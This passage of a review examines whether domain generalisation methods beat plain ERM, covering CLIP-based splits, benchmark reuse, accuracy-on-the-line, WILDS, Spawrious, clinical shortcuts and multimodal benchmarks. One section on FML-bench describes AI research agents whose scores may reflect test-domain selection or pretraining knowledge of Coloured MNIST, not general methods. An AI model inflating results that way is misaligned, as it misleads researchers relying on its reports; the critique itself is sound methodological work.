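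The alignment score measures only how well CLIP matches an image to its label, so the second group doesn't necessarily contain unfamiliar images, despite what the names suggest. Teterwak and colleagues also compared each test image with its nearest neighbour among the 400 million pretraining images. That similarity predicted accuracy after fine-tuning only weakly, while the alignment score predicted it well, so having seen a similar image during pretraining evidently matters less than having learned to match it to the right label.

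They trained every method on the full, unsplit training domains and tested it on each group separately. These are averages over five datasets:

| Method | Well-aligned images (%) | Poorly aligned images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| ERM | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| CORAL | 70.6 | 45.8 |
| MIRO | 81.7 | 52.4 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| MIRO with weight averaging | 84.1 | 57.2 |
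| Trained on the test domain as well | 91.0 | 75.8 |

MIRO keeps the network's features close to CLIP's, and CLIPood averages the fine-tuned weights with the original ones. ERM does neither, and it makes CLIP worse on both groups, by 7.9 and 1.1 points. Methods designed to preserve pretrained knowledge therefore have an obvious advantage over it. But Teterwak and colleagues used the settings each method's developers recommend instead of tuning all the methods equally, so a lower learning rate might have helped ERM too.

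They conclude that current methods mostly exploit pretraining and learn few new features that generalise. The low scores in the last column support this only in part. The poorly aligned images are harder for any model, since even training on the test domain reaches only 75.8%. In many of them, the labelled object is small and appears among other objects. CLIPood also improves on untouched CLIP by 9.0 points on the poorly aligned images, compared with 5.7 points on the well-aligned ones, so it seems to learn something from the training domains that CLIP lacked.

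About two thirds of the remaining 18.7-point average gap comes from one dataset, TerraIncognita. On its poorly aligned images, CLIPood scores 19.9%, compared with 83.2% for the model that also trained on the test domain. On poorly aligned OfficeHome images, CLIPood beats that model by two points. The split helps find images on which pretraining is not enough, but the result for TerraIncognita's wildlife-camera images does not extend to all poorly aligned images.

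### Years of tests on the same domains

Test results can also influence later work without any single paper breaking the rules. A hyperparameter search range can reflect earlier test results even if researchers choose values within it without using test labels, as in some of the Coloured MNIST studies. Yu and colleagues point out that DomainBed's rules do not prevent this. Their change to MMD's search range is more defensible because they based it on the training loss.

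Selection also happens between papers. PACS dates from 2017, and *Prompt Disentanglement via Language Guidance and Representation Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2025) still evaluates on it and the other four standard image datasets in DomainBed. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* uses three of the same five. If researchers develop many variants and mainly publish those that beat the previous best on PACS, the field is selecting on the labels of the same 9,991 images. Part of the published gain is then luck from taking the best of many scores.

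This reuse is easy to document, but the resulting bias is hard to measure. A direct test would be to collect new photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the seven PACS classes and score the published methods on them. If newer methods lost more of their lead over ERM than older ones did, that would suggest overfitting to the original images.

### Which score do AI research agents see?

AI research agents could make this reuse much faster. These agents use a language model to propose a change to the code, run the experiment and choose the next change based on the result. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on 18 machine-learning tasks, with three runs per task and 100 steps per run. Two of the tasks ask the agent to improve ERM in DomainBed, one on Coloured MNIST and one on OfficeHome. Across the six agents, that allows up to 1,800 attempted improvements on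 each dataset in a single study.

The agents see only validation scores and cannot edit the evaluation code. At the end of each run, the software picks the version with the best validation score and tests it once. This is much stricter than the first version of the benchmark, *FML-bench*, in which Zou, Lam and colleagues (2025) reported the best test result from any step, then the best of three runs. Each published score could therefore be the highest of 300 test results. On Coloured MNIST, accuracy rose from 22.5% to 50.4%, but 50.4% is no better than guessing. Two very different agents both scored exactly 50.36%, as they would if both had produced a network that gives the same answer for every image.

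In the 2026 version, the best run raised accuracy on Coloured MNIST from a baseline of 28.7% to 74.1%, close to the 75% that a model would get by recognising every shape correctly. But Zou and colleagues do not specify which domain the validation images come from. If they came from the two training domains, where colour predicts the label better than shape does, the software would have rejected the successful solution.

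Their other results rule that case out. OpenEvolve, the agent behind the best run, improved test accuracy on Coloured MNIST by an average of 24.2 points. Across nine tasks including this one, its validation and test improvements differed by an average of only 1.4 points on the benchmark's common scale. Even if the whole difference came from Coloured MNIST, it would be 12.4 points there, so validation accuracy must have risen by at least 11.8 points. ERM already scores close to the maximum of 85% on images from the training domains, so accuracy on those images could not have risen that much.

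The agents' validation score must therefore have included images on which colour predicts the label poorly. If these came from a separate domain, the agents had one more labelled domain than the standard protocol allows. If they were other images from the test domain, each run was a form of test-domain selection with 100 queries, five times DomainBed's limit. In either case, 74.1% is not comparable with the scores IRM or ERM gets under fair selection.

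A language model may also have learnt about the test in pretraining. The task description names Coloured MNIST, and papers about the dataset explain that colour is the misleading feature. An agent that has learnt this can remove the colour, which solves the task but doesn't show that the agent found a general method.

The OfficeHome results are also hard to interpret because the ERM baseline scores 86.3%, about 20 points above its usual score on held-out domains with the same network. Zou and colleagues do not explain the difference, but the average may include images from the training domains. Agents improved on the baseline by an average of 0.5 to 1.4 points.

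A hidden test at the end of each run does not prevent selection from one study to the next either. After comparing the six agents, Zou and colleagues had seen hundreds of test scores. They then designed a seventh agent around the patterns they had found. The new agent was never shown a test score, but they tested it on the same 18 tasks, using a constant for each task that they had calculated from the earlier runs. Its average improvement was 0.208 on the common scale, compared with 0.193 for the best of the original six.

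## Does parity with ERM reflect the methods or the datasets?

Parity with ERM reflects both the methods and the datasets, and how much each contributes depends on the method. IRM and VREx were designed for data with shortcuts that work in training but fail at test time. Most standard datasets lack such shortcuts, so parity there is weak evidence against these penalties. The same datasets contain large changes in visual style, so they are a reasonable test of methods such as RSC and SagNet. Where researchers have planted a harmful shortcut, some methods clearly beat ERM, but IRM has gained little without test labels.

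If the methods add nothing, they should do no better than ERM even when a shortcut that works in the training domains fails in the test domain. If the datasets explain the parity, the methods should beat ERM in that case and match it on ordinary datasets.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared many models on familiar data (new examples from the training distribution) and on shifted data. The two accuracies were strongly correlated on variants of the image datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, on satellite images and on wildlife photographs. The relation is close to a straight line once each accuracy is converted with $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function. Formally, there is a slope $a$ and a small $\epsilon$ such that every model $f$ satisfies

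$$\big|\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{familiar}}(f)) - a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f))\big| \le \epsilon.$$

An invariance penalty stops a network from using some features that help on familiar data, with the aim of improving accuracy on other data. If $a$ is positive and penalised models lie on the same line, losing those features lowers both accuracies. For example, the cow classifier would do worse if it ignored grass, even in another country, as long as cows there also stand on grass. In that case, tuning can at best weaken the penalty until the model matches ERM. Model selection is then easy because, as *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) points out, one can pick the model with the highest familiar accuracy.

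### When a benchmark can expose a shortcut

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most benchmarks cannot test robustness to shortcuts. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on a shortcut, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. Put simply, the shortcut's link with the label must reverse or become sufficiently weak in the test domain, according to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a 2024 workshop paper by some of the same researchers.

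A simplified case with invented numbers shows why weakening can be enough. Suppose the label is +1 or −1, and a network sees a stable signal and a shortcut. Each signal is the label times a strength, plus standard normal noise. Both strengths are 1 in training, and the shortcut has strength $m$ in the test domain. A network that uses only the stable signal is right $\Phi(1)$ = 84.1% of the time everywhere. ERM weights the two signals equally, which gives 92.1% in training and $\Phi((1+m)/\sqrt{2})$ in the test domain:

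| Shortcut's strength in the test domain, $m$ | ERM (%) | Stable signal only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.1 | 84.1 |
| 0.7 | 88.5 | 84.1 |
| 0.41 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| 0 | 76.0 | 84.1 |
| −1 | 50.0 | 84.1 |

A method that ignores the shortcut outperforms ERM only if the shortcut loses almost 60% of its strength. In a milder shift, ERM does better even though it relies on the shortcut.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a set of chest X-rays in which images of collapsed lungs often showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will also do well at a second hospital if its images come from treated patients. The fault would show up only in images of untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

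Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues checked datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, a collection of shifts from real applications. They found that most show accuracy on the line, and they call these datasets misspecified for testing robustness to shortcuts. Coloured MNIST meets the condition for a well-specified test by construction when −90% is the test domain. For new benchmarks, they suggest looking for events that changed a correlation naturally, such as a pandemic.

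A positive line is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that a dataset has no harmful shortcut. Researchers usually measure the line across networks of very different quality, and better networks tend to do better everywhere. In the simplified case, let the shortcut vanish in the test domain ($m = 0$), and compare a weak network, which reads the stable signal with strength 0.5, with a strong one, which reads it with strength 2:

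| Network | Uses the shortcut | Familiar accuracy (%) | Shifted accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | no | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| Weak | yes | 86.8 | 58.8 |
| Strong | no | 97.7 | 97.7 |
| Strong | yes | 98.7 | 96.3 |

The shortcut harms both networks in the test domain, even though the correlation across the four models is 0.88 after the $\Phi^{-1}$ conversion. A method that removed the shortcut could therefore still improve performance in that domain.

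### Subsets where better models do worse

Averaging over test images can hide harm too. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for test images on which the line runs the other way. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset, with architectures from AlexNet to vision transformers, and recorded which test images each model classified correctly. Their procedure, OODSelect, then searches for a subset of a given size $S$ on which accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with familiar accuracy. It gives each image a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1 and uses gradient descent to minimise

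$$\mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{familiar}},\,\mathrm{acc}^{s}_{\text{shifted}}\big) + \lambda\Big(S-\sum_j s_j\Big)^2.$$

The second term keeps the subset close to the requested size. Sixty per cent of the models determine the subset, 20% serve for validation, and the reported correlation comes from the remaining 20%. The table gives the largest subset on each test set with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower:

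| Dataset (test domain) | Correlation, all examples | Largest subset | Correlation in subset | Rank correlation in subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR) | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides, hospital 5) | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| VLCS (LabelMe) | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
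| Camelyon17 (hospital 4) | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| TerraIncognita (L46) | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS (sketch) | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | +0.35 |

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues say that their conclusions don't change when they use rank correlations, which are less sensitive to outliers. This is true of the chest X-rays, but on PACS and at hospital 5 the rank correlation is positive, so a few unusual models may produce the negative result. PACS therefore shows little sign of a hidden shortcut, at least when sketches are the test domain.

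Some selection effect is inevitable, since the procedure looks for the most negative correlation. But a subset that only fitted the quirks of some models should not give a negative correlation on others. The X-ray result persists, though it is weaker, even when the two groups of models come from different architecture families. Random subsets keep the positive correlation, and so do the 55,000 most often misclassified X-rays, at 0.84. The evidence from VLCS is weaker. The 800 most often misclassified images give −0.23, compared with −0.33 for the selected ones, and both figures have standard errors above 0.15.

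A negative correlation also does not identify its cause. The X-ray collections differ in their annotation guidelines, and a model that learns the training hospitals' conventions well will be wrong more often where the test hospital labels the same finding differently. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that fitting noisy training labels can also make the correlation negative, and that stopping training early makes it positive again. On TerraIncognita, the selected images do look different, with hidden animals and infrared shots instead of centred bobcats in daylight. Automatic descriptions of the other subsets were less convincing, including one that described images from VLCS, a collection of everyday photographs, as "x-ray or radiographic".

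Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues recommend the large subsets as targets for evaluation, but comparing a penalty with ERM on them would be unfair. The procedure chose these images because models with lower accuracy on familiar domains do better on them, so a penalty that merely damaged a network could raise its score. The models in the study also differ in architecture, pretraining and hyperparameters, so the results do not show whether a different training objective would help.

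### New features or changed correlations

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, separate two kinds of shift. In diversity shift, features appear in only one of the training and test sets, as with the look of a sketch when all the training images are photographs. In correlation shift, the same features appear in both, but their relation to the label changes. Let $p$ and $q$ be the training and test distributions of the features $z$ that do not determine the label. Let $\mathcal S$ contain the values found in only one distribution and $\mathcal T$ those found in both. The two shifts are

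$$D_{\text{div}}=\frac12\int_{\mathcal S}|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz,$$

$$D_{\text{cor}}=\frac12\int_{\mathcal T}\sqrt{p(z)q(z)}\sum_y|p(y|z)-q(y|z)|\,dz.$$

Both formulas give values between 0 and 1. If colour matches the label in 90% of training images and 10% of test images, the second formula gives 0.8. To estimate the shifts on real data, Ye and colleagues train a network to tell the training set from the test set, then compare the distributions of its features in the two sets. Their estimate for the colour example was 0.67.

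PACS, OfficeHome, TerraIncognita and Camelyon17 turned out to have mainly diversity shift. Coloured MNIST, NICO (animals and vehicles in different contexts) and a modified version of the CelebA faces had mainly correlation shift. The distinction is still in use, for example in *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026). Ye and colleagues then compared sixteen methods, using ResNet-18 on everything except Coloured MNIST. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent:

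| Method | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | Camelyon17 | Coloured MNIST | CelebA | NICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 81.5 | 63.3 | 42.6 | 94.7 | 29.9 | 87.2 | 72.1 |
| RSC | 82.8 | 62.9 | 43.6 | 94.9 | 28.6 | 85.9 | 74.3 |
| CORAL | 81.6 | 63.8 | 38.3 | 94.2 | 30.0 | 86.3 | 70.8 |
| IRM | 81.1 | 63.0 | 42.0 | 95.0 | 60.2 | 85.4 | 73.3 |
| VREx | 81.8 | 63.5 | 40.7 | 94.1 | 56.3 | 87.3 | 71.5 |
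| Group DRO | 80.4 | 63.2 | 36.8 | 95.2 | 32.5 | 87.5 | 71.0 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that no method consistently beats ERM on both kinds of shift, and that the choice of method should depend on the kind of shift. Their ranking supports the second conclusion only weakly. It gives a method a point whenever the method's accuracy is above ERM's error bar. On PACS that error bar is 0.0, so CORAL earns a point for a lead of 0.1. VREx and Group DRO rank above ERM on correlation shift only because of Coloured MNIST.

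The CelebA result is hard to explain by the datasets alone. The correlation changes there, and Ye and colleagues even selected models with test-domain labels, yet the best method beat ERM by only 0.3 points. The dataset could still be responsible, since ERM already scores 87.2% and the correlation may not have weakened enough to make the shortcut harmful. $D_{\text{cor}}$ measures how much a correlation changes, not whether ignoring the feature would improve accuracy.

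The diversity results are harder to attribute to the datasets, because PACS and OfficeHome contain the changes in appearance that RSC and SagNet are designed to handle. Neither method beat ERM by more than 1.3 points on either dataset.

Some evidence suggests that matching methods to datasets can help. *OOD-Chameleon* (Jiang and Teney, 2025) trained a selector that picks high-performing algorithms for synthetic, image and language tasks. The selector would not have been useful if all methods performed equally well on each dataset.

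### Dogs on the wrong background

*Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) introduces a dataset in which the link between breed and background is certain to break at test time. It contains about 152,000 AI-generated photographs of four dog breeds on six backgrounds. In the one-to-one version, each breed has its own background in 97% of images in one training domain and 87% in the other. The remaining images of all breeds share one background. In the test domain, every breed appears on a background it never had in training. In the many-to-many version, two breeds share one pair of backgrounds and the other two share another pair, and the pairs swap at test time.

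Each version has three levels of difficulty. With training-domain validation, the average accuracies over the six test sets were:

| Method | ResNet-18 (%) | ResNet-50 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.1 | 70.2 |
| Group DRO | 63.5 | 72.6 |
| IRM | 60.6 | 71.9 |
| CORAL | 70.8 | 77.5 |
| CausIRL | 70.5 | 77.2 |
| MMD-AAE | 71.9 | 70.2 |

CausIRL and MMD-AAE, like CORAL, penalise differences in feature distributions. CORAL's lead of more than seven points with both networks is the best evidence here that real differences between methods don't show up on the usual datasets. It beat ERM on all six test sets with ResNet-18 and on five with ResNet-50. The same table is poor evidence for IRM, which was designed for this problem but finished 2.5 points below ERM with one network and 1.8 above with the other.

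Lynch and colleagues made two choices that favoured the alternatives to ERM. They gave the alternatives 10 extra trials to tune their own settings, on top of the 20 used to tune ERM's learning rate and weight decay. They also used ERM's performance to decide which combinations of breed and background counted as easy, medium or hard. These choices may have enlarged CORAL's lead, but the lead is so large and regular that they probably don't explain all of it.

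### Planted shortcuts in patient records

*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* adds a shortcut of varying strength to real data. The task is to predict which of 30,680 intensive-care patients will die in hospital, using records from their first 48 hours. The training domains are three regions of the United States, and the test domain is the South. Without the shortcut, ERM did as well as a model trained on data from the South, so the change of region alone was not a real test of generalisation.

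The researchers then added an artificial feature that copies the label with some errors. In the South, 90% of the copies are wrong. The scores below are AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor, so 0.5 is chance. The validation domain is a separate group of patients for whom half the copies are wrong:

| Copies wrong in training, on average | Training-domain validation: ERM | Best other method | Separate validation domain: ERM | Best other method |
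|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.305 | 0.400 | 0.678 | 0.733 |
| 30% | 0.694 | 0.726 | 0.697 | 0.757 |
| 50% | 0.865 | 0.872 | 0.865 | 0.868 |

Under training-domain validation, other methods clearly beat ERM only when the planted feature is very reliable in training and ERM scores below chance. Even then, the best of the seven other methods also scores below chance, while ERM scores about 0.87 without the planted feature. The researchers conclude that improvements become significant only when the planted shortcut is extreme.

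A second experiment does not quite fit that conclusion. The researchers added noise to each patient's admission weight and linked that noise to the outcome. When the link was the weaker of the two tested and the training regions differed widely, RVP, a close relative of VREx, scored 0.655 and ERM scored 0.556. With the stronger link, no method led ERM by more than 0.04 under the same selection rule. Evidently, the methods can gain little over ERM when a shortcut is too strong as well as when it is too weak. Larger differences between the training regions also helped ERM, which scored only 0.388 when the regions were more alike.

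The strongest evidence against the methods is that they gained little over ERM in a third experiment, even though the dataset was suitable. The shortcut was the patient's sex. The researchers sampled the training records so that 60% to 80% of the men died and 5% to 15% of the women. In the test region, 10% of the men and 50% of the women died. This reversal is the kind of shift that the misspecification argument requires. When the models could see the patient's sex, ERM scored 0.652 and the best alternative 0.657. When they could not, the scores were 0.766 and 0.782.

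### Setting the strength without test labels

Even if the datasets explain the parity with ERM, a practical problem remains. A penalty has little to gain when accuracy on the training domains closely predicts accuracy on new ones, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". It has more to gain when a shortcut learned in training fails in the test domain, but selecting models by their training-domain accuracy may then favour the shortcut, as on Coloured MNIST. Partly for this reason, Ye and colleagues used test-domain data to select models for that dataset and CelebA.

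Unlabelled test data help only partly. *Agreement-on-the-Line* uses how often pairs of models agree to check whether accuracy on the original and shifted data is linearly related, and to estimate accuracy on the shifted data. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) finds that with a spurious correlation, accuracy and agreement follow different moon-shaped curves, so the estimate becomes unreliable in the case that matters here.

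This conflict does not arise on every dataset. In the one-to-one version of Spawrious, a model that used only the background would classify about 94% of the training-domain images correctly, because some images have a background that appears with every breed. A model that recognised the dogs perfectly would get 100%. A model can therefore ignore the background without losing validation accuracy, and every method in the comparison reached 98% to 99% on data from the training domains. On Coloured MNIST, a quarter of the labels disagree with the digit's shape, so colour helps predict the label in a way that shape cannot. A fair selection rule can keep a useful penalty when the stable features are sufficient by themselves, but tends to reject it when the shortcut adds information to them.

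In the hard case, a better selection rule can raise the score more than a better method. In the clinical experiment with the most reliable planted feature, switching from training-domain validation to the separate validation domain raised ERM's score from 0.305 to 0.678. Changing the method under the original rule raised the score by less than 0.1. However, the researchers had designed the validation domain to be informative, and a hospital could not count on having one like it.

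Validation data that include a few exceptions to the shortcut can also mislead. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested methods that correct a trained network, and tuned them on accuracy averaged over groups of examples. On one version of CelebA, applying the correction at the place in the network that scored best in validation did not give the best test results. Some groups had very few validation examples, and with only two in a group, a long search can find a model that gets both right by chance.

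## Do gains shrink outside the standard image benchmarks?

Gains mostly shrink outside the standard image benchmarks. On hospital, wildlife and satellite images, and on smartphone sensor data, domain generalisation methods rarely beat ERM under a shared protocol. The main exceptions are some methods that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. A few of these beat ERM by five to eight points, but much of that gain probably comes from combining the inputs better rather than from handling differences between domains.

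### Hospitals, cameras and regions

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets whose domains differ as they would in practice. For example, a tumour detector has to work at a new hospital, and an animal classifier on a new wildlife camera. Several of the datasets have far more domains than DomainBed's: 323 cameras, 2,586 product reviewers and 8,421 code repositories. WILDS also provides separate domains for validation. The wildlife dataset, iWildCam, has 243 cameras for training, 32 for choosing settings and 48 for testing.

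Koh and colleagues used the validation domains to decide when to stop training and to set the penalty weights of CORAL and IRM. These are three of their results, in per cent:

| Dataset | Domains | Measure | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 323 cameras | macro F1 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 | 5 hospitals | accuracy | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
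| FMoW (satellite images) | 16 years × 5 regions | accuracy in the worst region | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |

Macro F1 combines missed animals and false alarms into one score per species, then averages those scores, so rare species count as much as common ones.

CORAL's 1.8-point lead on iWildCam is the only win over ERM in 25 comparisons on nine of the datasets. The tenth, CivilComments, consists of online comments that mention various demographic groups. It poses a different problem because all the groups also appear in training and the score is the accuracy on the worst group. Group DRO, which was designed to improve worst-group performance, reached 70.0%, compared with 56.0% for ERM. CORAL and IRM also gained about ten points, but Koh and colleagues attribute this to their implementation, which showed the network more examples from the smaller groups.

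ERM left plenty of room for improvement. On Camelyon17 it scored 93.2% on held-out images from the training hospitals and 70.3% at the test hospital. A shortage of domains can't fully explain the methods' failure either, since IRM scored half as much as ERM even with 243 training cameras. On a dataset of cell images, IRM scored 8.2% and ERM 29.9%. The search probably did not include a weak enough penalty, as with IRM's poor results on DomainNet.

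Validation on unseen domains worked better here than in DomainBed. Koh and colleagues found that models chosen this way were at least as good as those chosen by validation on the training domains. They suggest that the number of domains may explain the difference. An average over 32 cameras is much less noisy than an average over three styles of picture.

### What later work on WILDS found

Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Baselines in the Wild*, showed that the WILDS baseline was poorly tuned. On FMoW, they reduced ERM's batch size from 64 to 20, and its accuracy in the worst region rose from 31.4% to 34.4%. A higher learning rate and more frequent checkpoints brought it to 34.8%. Fish, a method that encourages updates from different training domains to point in the same direction, had a published score of 34.6%. Tuning therefore removed Fish's lead of 2.3 points over the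 original ERM score without any change to the training objective. The tuned ERM was also 3.8 points better than Fish in overall accuracy. The same tuning might also have improved Fish, but Irie and colleagues did not test this.

They also found that validation on unseen cameras can be misleading. From the same iWildCam training runs, they chose one set of checkpoints by accuracy and another by macro F1. The checkpoints chosen by accuracy were 2.5 points more accurate on the validation cameras (66.6% against 64.1%) but slightly less accurate on the test cameras (68.6% against 69.0%).

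Irie and colleagues point out another difficulty for methods that use domain labels. Half of the cameras recorded fewer than five of the 182 species. If one camera mostly records deer and another mostly birds, a penalty such as CORAL pushes the network to give deer and birds similar features. This may limit how much such methods can gain on iWildCam, although CORAL did slightly better than ERM there. Irie and colleagues say the explanation needs further analysis.

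Some later methods report gains on WILDS. *Domain Generalization via Rationale Invariance* (2023) finds that ERM beats nearly all other methods on FMoW, but that its own method beats ERM on all four datasets tested, by over ten points on Camelyon17. However, it runs ERM with default settings, and the FMoW result shows how much these can understate the baseline. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* tests a method that learns how images vary between domains and then trains the classifier to ignore that variation. With settings chosen on the WILDS validation domains, the method gained about one point on FMoW, less than Irie and colleagues gained by changing the batch size.

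Gains on Camelyon17 need particular care to interpret because results vary so much between runs. ERM's standard deviation was 6.4 points in the original study. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021), which introduced Fish, used extra random seeds on this dataset for that reason. It reports much higher accuracy for Fish than for ERM, but Fish's best results came from starting with a network that ERM had already partly trained, so when to switch from ERM to Fish is another setting to tune.

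### Video, sound and vibration

In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Hao Dong and colleagues trained 7,402 networks to compare nine methods, including ERM, on data that combine several kinds of input. They used six datasets:

- EPIC-Kitchens has eight actions filmed from the wearer's viewpoint in three kitchens.
- HAC has seven actions performed by humans, animals and cartoon characters.
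- HUST Motor has vibration and sound recordings of motor faults under four operating conditions.
- Three sentiment datasets, in English and Chinese, contain video, sound and text, and each dataset is one domain.

For each method and dataset, Dong and colleagues tried the default settings and ten random ones. They chose among these by training-domain validation, retrained the winner with two more seeds and averaged the three scores. Every method had the same data splits, feature extractors, optimiser and training budget. The last column shows how far the eight specialised methods were ahead of ERM on average:

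| Task and inputs | ERM (%) | Best method | Its score (%) | Its lead (points) | Mean lead of all eight (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens, video and audio | 59.8 | MBCD | 64.9 | +5.1 | +3.0 |
| HAC, video and audio | 68.9 | MOOSA | 71.0 | +2.0 | +0.6 |
| Motor faults, vibration and sound | 69.9 | MOOSA | 78.2 | +8.3 | +3.3 |
| Sentiment, video, audio and text | 65.6 | MOOSA | 66.6 | +1.0 | −1.3 |

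Dong and colleagues describe their gains over ERM as marginal, which fits the sentiment results but not the motor results. On the motor data, MOOSA beat ERM under all four operating conditions, by 6.8 to 9.1 points. The paired 95% interval for its average lead is 6.6 to 10.0 points, so the gain is clear even with only four domains. The interval is somewhat optimistic because MOOSA was chosen as the best of eight methods, but a second method, GMP, also beat ERM, by 7.6 points.

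MOOSA's results are also unusually consistent. Dong and colleagues ran further tests on the two action datasets with other combinations of video, audio and optical flow (the motion between frames). Including the four tasks in the table, MOOSA beat ERM in all ten comparisons. On HAC with video and audio, they consider its two-point lead comparable to the variation between seeds. The lead is about 1.7 times its standard error, and MOOSA ranked first or second with every seed, while ERM ranked between fifth and seventh.

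The other methods are much less dependable. MBCD was best on EPIC-Kitchens with video and audio but worst on motor faults, where it scored slightly below ERM. GMP was second on motor faults but 3.3 points below ERM on sentiment. Anyone who chose a method by its results on one task could easily have lost accuracy on another.

Even MOOSA's lead on the action datasets depends on the network. Dong and colleagues repeated the video and audio comparison for five methods with transformers in place of convolutional networks. These are the leads over ERM, in points:

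| Method | EPIC-Kitchens, convolutional | EPIC-Kitchens, transformer | HAC, convolutional | HAC, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOOSA | +4.0 | −1.1 | +2.0 | −0.9 |
| MBCD | +5.1 | +0.7 | +1.2 | −1.3 |
| SimMMDG | +3.7 | −0.2 | +1.9 | +0.1 |
| JAT | +3.2 | 0.0 | +0.8 | +1.5 |

On HAC, the transformers raised ERM's accuracy by almost six points, which may have left less room for the other methods to improve on it. This does not explain the results on EPIC-Kitchens, where ERM did almost four points worse with transformers and the other methods' accuracy fell even more. This check did not cover the motor-fault gain, so it is unclear whether that gain depends on the network in the same way.

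Dong and colleagues acknowledge that ten random trials may miss the best settings. They argue that this cannot explain the marginal gains they found, because it handicaps ERM and the specialised methods equally. But as in DomainBed, an equal number of trials favours ERM, which has fewer settings to search. Trying each method's default settings helps to offset this advantage. On action recognition, however, the defaults may reflect earlier test results, since the HAC dataset, for example, comes from the paper that proposed SimMMDG. The defaults are less of a concern for motor faults, because earlier work concentrated on action recognition.

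### Better fusion or better generalisation?

Many of these methods were designed to combine different kinds of input better, which could raise accuracy even if the domains did not differ. MOOSA, for instance, trains the network to predict one kind of input from another and to solve jigsaw puzzles made from several kinds. It also balances how much each kind influences the prediction.

Training on a single domain gives some evidence for this. With only one training kitchen, a method has no differences between training domains to remove. MBCD still led ERM by 5.8 points on EPIC-Kitchens with video and audio, slightly more than its lead with two training kitchens.

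A second benchmark from 2026 allows a more direct check. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MMDG-Bench*, use the same name for their benchmark as Dong and colleagues, and the two studies share EPIC-Kitchens and HAC. Zhan and colleagues first add four techniques for combining inputs to plain training. They then add one domain generalisation technique: mixup, MMD, MIRO or contrastive learning, which pulls together the features of examples from the same class. They apply it either before or after combining the inputs. Averaged over both orders, their published scores for video, audio and optical flow show these changes in accuracy, in points:

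| Dataset and network | Adding the combining techniques to plain training | Then adding a domain generalisation technique |
|---|---|---|
| HAC, convolutional | +5.5 | −0.6 |
| HAC, transformer | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| EPIC-Kitchens, convolutional | +3.6 | −0.1 |
| EPIC-Kitchens, transformer | +4.6 | +1.0 |

The techniques for combining inputs add 3.2 points on average, while the domain generalisation techniques add nothing. Zhan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that domain generalisation is the key to better results. They base this on a comparison of their ten variants with earlier methods, but two of the ten use only ERM with the combining techniques, and those two already achieve most of the improvement.

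Their highest average on HAC with convolutional networks, 72.1% with MMD, is also doubtful. The three domain scores published for that variant average 71.1%, which would put it below the 71.8% for the same set-up without MMD.

The choice of settings also favoured the added techniques. Zhan and colleagues tried five strengths for each technique and chose the EPIC-Kitchens values using average accuracy on the dataset's three tasks, the same measure they report as the result. This appears to be test-domain selection. EPIC-Kitchens with transformers is the only row where the techniques show an average gain.

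The same technique can help or harm depending on where it is applied. In a test on detecting fake faces, Zhan and colleagues averaged the rates at which fake faces were accepted and real faces were rejected. Adding MMD after combining the inputs lowered this average error from 19.1% to 14.4%, but adding it before combining them raised the error from 18.7% to 22.5%. The test covered only three domains, so these results do not establish a general rule about the order.

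Pretraining made a much larger difference on HAC than any of these methods. Dong and colleagues tested CLIP, the image and text model described earlier, without training it on HAC. Its largest version scored 91.1%, about 20 points more than the best specialised method using video and audio, and close to the 92.8% of a model trained on the test domain. HAC's shift from humans to animals and cartoons resembles the style changes in PACS, which large collections of web images cover well. On EPIC-Kitchens, the best pretrained model without further training scored only 39.7%, 20 points below ERM.

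### Activity recognition from smartphone sensors

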